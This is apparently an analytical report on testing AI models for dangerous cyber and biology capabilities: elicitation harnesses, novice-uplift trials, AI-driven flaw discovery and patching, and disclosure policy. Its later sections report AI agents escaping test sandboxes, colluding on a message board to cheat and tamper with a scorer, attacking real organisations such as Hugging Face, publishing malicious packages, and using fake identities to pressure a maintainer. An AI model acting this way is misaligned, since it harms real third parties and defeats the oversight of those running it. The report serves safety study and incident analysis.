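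The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions. A tester looking for the limit of a dangerous capability should use the stronger set-up, since an attacker has no reason to avoid features that help. Even the stronger set-up might not be the best possible. The gap between the two scores may also be smaller on tasks that depend less on remembering earlier moves.

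People can easily confuse what the model contributes to a score with what the harness contributes. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. An official who saw only the headline could not have known how much of the gain came from the model.

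### Novices in a laboratory

In all these tests, the model does the work itself. Many biological threats would require a person to do the work by hand, so testers also have to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to that person. Computer-based studies can measure part of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, recruited ten people without scientific backgrounds for written questions and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds for coding tasks. But good answers in these studies don't show that someone has the necessary lab skills, such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

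*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five tasks that represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals and equipment but no instructions beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

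The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, but the result counts against the idea that a 2025 model could quickly turn most beginners into competent virologists.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased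 it.

So few people finished that the trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their main result therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

Models that do well on biology tests helped little here, partly because they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials for one of the tasks. Users also might not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show people how to use their hands.

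If wrong answers were the main obstacle, a more accurate model could help beginners much more. Better answers would make less difference if the obstacle was manual skill or knowing what to ask, though a model that guided people through each step might still help. The trial can't show which explanation is right. It used models such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 arriving only in the last weeks, so it doesn't directly measure what models from late 2026 can do for a beginner.

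Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models ran without safety classifiers, but participants had only four hours of training in using them and no special software built around them. A determined group might include a trained biologist or spend months learning to use the models well. In other respects, the participants had an easier job than a real attacker would, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require them to combine the separate tasks into one project.

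### From the test to the world

The same gap exists in cybersecurity. UK AISI pointed out that an attacker using the Astra models would have to deal with the models' safeguards and monitoring, gain access to a real network, and evade its security team or act before the team could respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations not to read the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected network. UK AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

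However, Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which often contain old systems that nobody can repair properly. The absence of defenders in Zero Energy is little reassurance to a company with neglected computers and no security team. The findings may help such companies decide what to fix first, but attackers could attack before the repairs are finished.

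Even a well-equipped tester with a large budget sees only how a model behaves during the test, and the model may behave differently in use.

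## Whether testing offensive capability helps defenders

People who want governments and companies to test how well a model can attack usually say that the results help defenders. They argue that testing finds flaws in software, or reveals that a model has become good at finding them. They expect defenders to learn this before attackers do, and to repair their systems before attackers have an equally capable model.

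Every step can fail. Attackers may already know about the flaw. The volunteer who maintains the software may have no time to fix it, and a hospital may take a year to install the fix. If a test doesn't lead to a repair, defenders learn about a danger but are no safer.

When a model breaks into one of UK AISI's simulated networks, officials get a general warning, but no company learns where its own weaknesses are. The warning is only as useful as the preparations it prompts. Running the same model on real software produces a list of specific flaws to repair. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on such lists, so outsiders can track at least part of the process from discovery to repair.

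### From DARPA's contest to Project Glasswing

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already tried to automate both finding and fixing software flaws. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that could do both without human help in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. DARPA planted flaws in real programs so that it could score the results. In the final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and wrote working patches for 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted. But the contest didn't test whether busy maintainers would accept the patches or how long users would take to install them.

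Anthropic began a much larger effort on 7 April 2026, after concluding that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company kept the model from the general public and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million for open-source security groups. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The maintainers have since fixed it.

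Glasswing fits the argument for testing almost exactly, since a developer saw a dangerous capability and gave defenders the first chance to use it. Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to the project, according to CyberScoop.

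In October Anthropic claimed that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the figure came from a survey of only some partners, and that the true impact was probably at least five times greater. Many of the flaws are in the partners' own code, so outsiders can't check the total. The total also counts flaws whether or not they have been repaired, and an unrepaired flaw is still dangerous.

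### How many flaws got repaired

The record is better for open-source software, where Anthropic runs its own scans and publishes what happens to the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
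| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. In May the figure was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Although the share has doubled since then, the number of reported flaws that remain unpatched has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

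There are too few people to check and patch the flaws. Outside firms reproduce each flaw that Anthropic passes to them before anyone reports it, which is slow work. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported flaws went through those firms, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers. Volunteers maintain much of the software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that nobody has patched yet. Businesses repairing their own code move faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model.

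VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them new since September. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes fixes that maintainers released without a public notice. Outsiders would struggle to confirm those fixes, but they may not explain the whole gap. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has its own interest in how people rank them.

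VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of flaws, to Anthropic's work, and found that attackers had used only two of them, or 0.45%. Its researcher Patrick Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but that doesn't follow, because the rate is also low for the catalogue as a whole. Of roughly 95,000 entries this year, only about 200, or 0.2%, are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). VulnCheck used its own list, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The count also doesn't distinguish harmless flaws from those that attackers never used because defenders repaired them in time, which would be successes for the project.

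Garrity's point about quality is better supported. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 reports that came from a newer Anthropic scanning service. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers who have to review weak reports have less time for reports of dangerous flaws.

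The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wanted people to take its word for the rest. Some of the secrecy is routine, since Anthropic follows the usual practice of withholding details for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. In the meantime, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that people can later check that it hasn't altered the details. Schneier (2026) also denied, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, holding Mythos back gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic thought, because attackers could have done similar work with models already on sale.

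### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's defensive programme, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on repair. OpenAI says that since March its Codex Security tool has scanned over 30 million code changes in more than 30,000 codebases, and that people have marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, with over 500,000 more marked automatically. These totals are much larger than Anthropic's open-source figures, but the two aren't comparable, because a company can clear a warning about its own code in minutes without anyone outside agreeing that the warning was serious or that the fix works.

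Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak, is closer to Anthropic's open-source work. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, spent an initial five days working on 19 projects. SiliconANGLE (2026), relying on OpenAI's account, reported that they found hundreds of problems and got dozens of patches accepted. A human engineer checks each finding before a maintainer sees it. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* notes that many of the findings are still confidential, so independent reviewers have little to examine.

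OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, charities and operators of essential services. These organisations are much more likely to need help than Apple or Google. But even with cheaper access, a small water company may have nobody who can act on what the model finds.

AI could do more of the repair work, as DARPA's contest suggested. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A bad patch can create a new flaw, which The Hacker News says research by 1Password and Veracode has demonstrated. Large companies can at least do the checking. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, compared with about 100 a month last year, but someone then has to install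 all those fixes.

### How long the head start lasts

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates how soon attackers can download models as capable as the best closed ones. It covers two leading Chinese open-weight models. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the networks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

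Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task but complied after they repeated the request a few times. An attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

Whether four to seven months is long enough depends on how quickly people install patches. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws attackers were known to be using, and that about 8% remained unfixed after a year. These figures predate the surge in flaws found by AI. Organisations may now patch faster because the danger is better known, or more slowly because they have many more patches to install.

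As an illustration, suppose a model finds a flaw on the day its developer gives defenders access to the model. If checking and reporting the flaw take 30 days, which is a guess, and writing the patch takes the two weeks that Anthropic reported, the patch is ready on day 44. Attackers get an equally good open-weight model around day 120 if open-weight models lag by four months, or around day 210 if they lag by seven.

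| Time to install the patch | Day the repair is finished | Days exposed with a four-month gap | Days exposed with a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 days | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 days | 224 | 104 | 14 |
| 365 days | 409 | 289 | 199 |

A well-run bank would finish in time. A hospital that takes a year, perhaps because only the manufacturer may alter the old software on its scanners, would stay exposed for roughly six and a half to nine and a half months. A delay at the start would make every organisation finish later. If checking the flaw took 150 days instead of 30, even the organisation that installs patches in 55 days would finish on day 219, too late under either assumption. Such delays are plausible, since outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws Anthropic had found by November.

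The real gap could be longer than the example assumes. UK AISI compared the Chinese models with closed models released before Mythos Preview, and warned that open-weight developers might take longer to match the jump to Mythos Preview. The British and American institutes later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it had overtaken GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder.

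However, attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model, because they can find the flaw by comparing the code before and after a patch. Help Net Security reports that Google found at least one operation in which an AI agent turned a new patch into a working attack without human help. For anyone slow to update, the danger can therefore begin on day 44, when the patch comes out. Some attackers start even earlier, such as a group of suspected Chinese spies who used a flaw in VMware's server management software for more than two months before a fix existed.

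Slow patching was already a problem before frontier models existed. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many hospitals and companies around the world had not installed the patch.

### Where nobody can write a patch

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of machines, but nobody can do that for the human immune system. If testers discover that a model can help someone make a virus more contagious, the closest thing to a patch is a vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed unusually quickly, and they still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. Most of the world waited much longer for a dose.

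Testing a model's biological capabilities helps defenders mainly by showing them where to put barriers. A developer can strengthen the model's safeguards or delay its release. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Governments can stockpile drugs, monitor sewage for new diseases and start work on vaccines against whole families of viruses. These measures make an attack harder or less deadly, but they don't remove the weakness it exploits.

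Offensive testing clearly helped defenders in DNA screening, the part of biology that most resembles software, because it found flaws in programs that their makers could change. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer and found that the programs DNA companies use to screen orders missed many of the altered versions. The researchers told the programs' makers privately before publishing, and several released updates. The updated programs still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

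It is less clear how finding a new way to make a disease worse helps defenders. They may need years to prepare for it, while an attacker needs only the finding and a laboratory. Testers can reduce this problem by measuring whether a model gives useful help with known dangers instead of asking it to invent new ones. Those measurements are enough to set safeguards. Zelikow and colleagues wanted to go further and build models meant to do harm. The case for that is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity because defenders can do much less with what they learn.

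### Flaws that an agency would rather keep

As Leicht warned, an agency such as the NSA may prefer to keep a software flaw for spying instead of reporting it to the maker. Such secrecy can turn out very badly, as it did with the WannaCry ransomware. The NSA had reportedly used the underlying Windows flaw for years before someone stole the agency's attack tool, and the thieves published the tool a month before the ransomware spread.

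The US government settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw that isn't public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they can't agree, the case goes to a board that normally meets once a month and includes the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments as well as the CIA and the NSA. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations against the harm to the public if an enemy found it. It also considers the effects on American companies and allies.

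The charter favours telling the maker about a flaw in most cases, and each year the agencies must reconsider the flaws they withhold. But secret agreements with foreign governments or contractors can restrict what the agencies disclose, and the public doesn't learn how many flaws they withhold.

The process suits a time when serious flaws were scarce. The government said it used the process to disclose 39 flaws in 2023. Anthropic alone reported 5,087 to maintainers in about a year. If a board spent fifteen minutes on each, it would need almost 32 weeks of full-time meetings. Agencies would agree on most flaws without a meeting, but every agency with an interest would still have to look at each flaw within a week.

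The process doesn't stop Anthropic or OpenAI from reporting a flaw directly to a maintainer, and once they do, the government can't expect to keep the flaw for itself. The harder case is an agency that runs a model on its own secure computers and finds thousands of flaws that no company has seen. The agency could easily claim that it needs time to study them. Meanwhile, it would have a far larger collection of possible weapons than the charter was written to handle.

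A flaw is useful to a spy only until others find it, so keeping flaws secret becomes less valuable as discovery speeds up. A 2017 RAND study of one private stockpile estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of its flaws in a year. At that rate, an agency that kept 1,000 flaws would lose about 57 a year. If AI tools raised the rate to 30%, it would lose 300, and hostile governments might find others without disclosing them.

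There are early signs that this is happening. The team behind OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers securely, has seen several cases where a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified, according to Hackaday. In September VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck later counted 1,670 duplicates, but Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw, so the count doesn't show that outsiders found the flaws first.

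If the agency can find a flaw with a commercial model, another customer may find it next week. It would make sense to reverse the process for such flaws, so that the agency reports them to the makers by default, gives a written reason for each one it withholds, and publishes the total withheld. Makers would still need help with the volume, because they could not handle five thousand reports at once.

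### A warning about cryptography

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned the public about AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and medical records private. American AI companies had told the agencies of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers reports that the agencies studied the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat, but called for faster upgrades. The agencies didn't name the affected systems.

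The agencies and companies had clearly learned something before the public did. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Eight companies backed the government's call. The fix is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist both ordinary and future quantum computers.

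That repair will take years. American and British officials have set a goal of early 2031, mainly for large organisations. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* says that a June order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to isolate and monitor anything they couldn't fix at once.

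Upgrading also can't protect data that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Cryptographers often say an organisation is in trouble if the time its data must stay secret, plus the time it needs to upgrade, is longer than the time until someone can break the old method. Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for ten years, its upgrade takes four, and attackers can break the old method in twelve. The total of fourteen years is two more than twelve, so any records that attackers copy in the last two years before the upgrade will become readable while they are still sensitive.

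There is some doubt about the replacement too. That same week Anthropic published papers, based on work by unreleased Claude models, about the mathematics behind two of the new standards. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes the company as saying the results have no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". The new quantum method beats older ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. But Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type of mathematical problem both standards depend on. It still recommended the standards as among the strongest available. Outsiders can't tell whether these papers are what the agencies had in mind.

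The warning probably did more good than silence would have, because an organisation can start a long upgrade without knowing exactly what is wrong. But without those details, it can't judge how urgent the upgrade is or which systems to upgrade first. Attackers can also take the warning as confirmation that there is a weakness to find. The agencies seem to have accepted that risk because the upgrade was already government policy, so they could call for more speed without revealing the weakness.

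### The rest of the security budget

Some critics fear that attention to frontier models will distract from ordinary security. Most attacks still don't need such a model. In November attackers exploited a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH that let them in if they typed a long enough password, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. The same month, the firewall maker SonicWall was still urging customers to replace ageing equipment. Hackaday reported that an attacker had planted malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC, by breaking into one supplier they all used.

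A hospital with two security staff can't read a thousand reports a month, but it doesn't need to. Of the nearly 1,100 flaws Microsoft fixed in November, only one was known to be under attack. Staff who start with the government's list of exploited flaws will usually do more good than staff who follow news about the latest model. Anthropic recommends keeping proper logs, tightening default settings and requiring a second proof of identity at login, and it admits that none of this advice is new. These measures help even when a patch comes late, so they are especially useful to organisations that will miss the head start.

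The critics have not shown that testing takes money from such work. A hospital board frightened by a test result may replace firewalls that its staff have complained about for years, or it may buy an AI product the hospital doesn't need. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often. A health ministry could find out fairly cheaply by comparing how quickly its hospitals installed urgent patches before and after the warnings of 2026.

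## Whether testing can itself cause harm or speed up dangerous capabilities

Testing an AI for dangerous capabilities can cause harm in three ways. The AI agent being tested (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) may attack real systems instead of simulated ones. A developer may reuse the test's tasks to train a stronger model. Criminals or rival governments may learn from published results what such a model could do for them. In 2026, agents attacked real organisations during tests several times. There is much less evidence of harm from reused tasks or published results.

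### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company left out many of the protections its customers' versions have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they exploited flaws in the test's supporting software, got online, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

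OpenAI's agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, and by then agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

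METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents already had a general way to obtain the hidden answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would reject answers found by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so attacking Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

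METR and Redwood took no payment for this work, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess the company's safeguards or planned repairs.

Testers usually treat each attempt at a task as independent. Here, one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others, so an action that agents working alone might rarely have found spread to more than half of the group. The choice of tasks made this worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with very large computing budgets kept working on problems that may have had no proper solution.

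### Anthropic looks back through its tests

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incident in April. All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

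Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It took login details from a company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It carried on even after its reasoning identified the company as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company, and then used that company's login details to go further. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it had evidence that the target was real.

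Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that its newest model was the one that stopped, but acknowledges that three incidents in three different tests can't establish that newer models behave better. The first two organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions, so the lack of complaints did not show that a test had gone well.

Google and Meta have also disclosed cases from Irregular's tests. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. When one firm tests several developers' models, each developer doesn't have to build its own simulated networks, but a weakness in the firm's set-up can affect all of them.

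### UK AISI's open connection

UK AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, which it describes in its *Incident Report*. The institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access, with the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Unusual traffic alerted the institute's security team on 28 July, and the institute shut down every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but said several attempts had come close to succeeding.

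The agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, but OpenAI pointed out in its account of the test that nobody had told them how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. That explains only part of the behaviour, because an agent sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed.

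Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, in 43 attempts (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, in 35 attempts (about 3%). Those rates are hard to interpret because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents reused. Anthropic's review found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Much of the difference probably arose because UK AISI gave its agents an open connection, whereas most of Anthropic's tests were meant to be sealed. Even at Anthropic's rate, 100,000 runs would produce about four intrusions, and large developers run tests on that scale.

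### Attack tests and ordinary training

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations, and UK AISI's incident, all came from tests of offensive capability, in which people had told a model to attack something. Similar behaviour also appeared outside such tests, during OpenAI training runs that began weeks before the ExploitGym incident. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on 12 May and first got unintended internet access on 26 May. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) as of security.

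OpenAI also missed chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says it failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team saw some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

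Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar. About half reached outside the companies, including to Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. The TechRadar article estimates that the true number is above 80. METR has also documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst ones.

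Ending offensive tests would therefore not remove the danger, but these tests do carry extra risk because they combine an instruction to attack with weaker safeguards and very hard tasks. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

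### The same behaviour in a simulation

In September UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which describes a test with no real targets. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install or build on. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra did this without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

The simulation let the institute study much the same behaviour as in July without relying on a volunteer to spot malicious code. It also let the institute compare models. But the increase doesn't necessarily mean that Astra is more inclined to break its limits, because a more skilful model can carry out attacks that a weaker one could not.

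A model that detects its targets are fake may also attack them when it would leave real ones alone. But nobody can count on models to tell simulated targets from real ones. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded from weak clues that the internet it had reached was staged. UK AISI still doesn't know to what extent its agents treated their real targets as fictional in July.

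### Turning a test into training

A developer can easily turn a capability test into training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An automated cyber test already has tasks, an environment and a scorer, so a developer could use almost the same software to train a model to hack better. Elicitation methods can also spread, and anyone who learns of a better set of tools can apply it without retraining the model.

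There is little direct evidence that developers have trained models on dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the summer's incidents don't describe either company doing so. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because AI companies seldom publish their training tasks and outsiders would struggle to recognise the effects of such training.

The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's ordinary training. One training run contributed to the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack. During that run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a software package exploited a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques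 in its cyber tests. The model could therefore have learned dangerous behaviour without being trained on any dangerous test.

Tests can also improve training. OpenAI is now creating tasks that reward a model for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But a model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of abandoning it. A developer that trains heavily on a particular test also learns much less from its results. Having outside testers keep some tasks from the developer's training staff would help with both problems.

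### The case for sharing results

Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center housed the testing team that became METR, made an early case for openness in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that sharing test tasks, results and even small improvements in agent design would reduce the overall risk from AI, although it might attract more investment. He reasoned that if people don't know what existing models can do, they may discover it suddenly later, with less time to prepare. He also considered agents built from language models relatively safe because people can follow the steps of their work.

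OpenAI's experience partly supports him on that last point, though it also shows that readable reasoning is of little use if nobody checks it. The company found that its existing system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not run the system on these tests.

Anthropic's review is better evidence for sharing. Anthropic began it because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and found intrusions that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. It identified all three incidents on 24 July, the day before agents in UK AISI's test began acting against real people. An immediate warning that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems might have persuaded the institute to close its internet connection. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026),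 slides from a May workshop, had already described continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments as a way to prevent harm, but much of the exchange that summer took place through blog posts.

### What published results can give away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. He distinguished detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from general ideas that are dangerous even without details. He also warned that drawing attention to already public information could increase the risk.

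These distinctions help testers decide what to publish. A transcript that contains a working attack is dangerous data. The news that a model broke into a hardened network for a few hundred dollars is only an idea, though a criminal could use it to decide where to spend money. Testers can often publish the score and withhold the transcript. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript from its incidents and held back the others to protect the victims.

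Sophisticated attackers probably learn little from a test score alone, since state-sponsored hackers were already automating attacks with commercial models in 2025. Less experienced criminals may learn more, but they also need access to a capable model. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by only four to seven months on cyber tasks, so withholding a result would probably give defenders only months to prepare. Nobody seems to have traced a particular attack, or a rival government's decision to speed up its programme, to a published test result. Such a link would be hard to find because attackers and governments don't usually explain where they got an idea.

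Published information about ExploitGym contributed to harm, though not in the way critics usually have in mind. After getting online, some agents read the test's paper and public code. The code helped them work out the answers, and the paper's description of the scoring prompted many of them to continue their attack. A private scorer might have prevented this, but it would also have made the test harder for independent researchers to check. Better containment would have made this trade-off unnecessary.

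### The comparison with gain-of-function research

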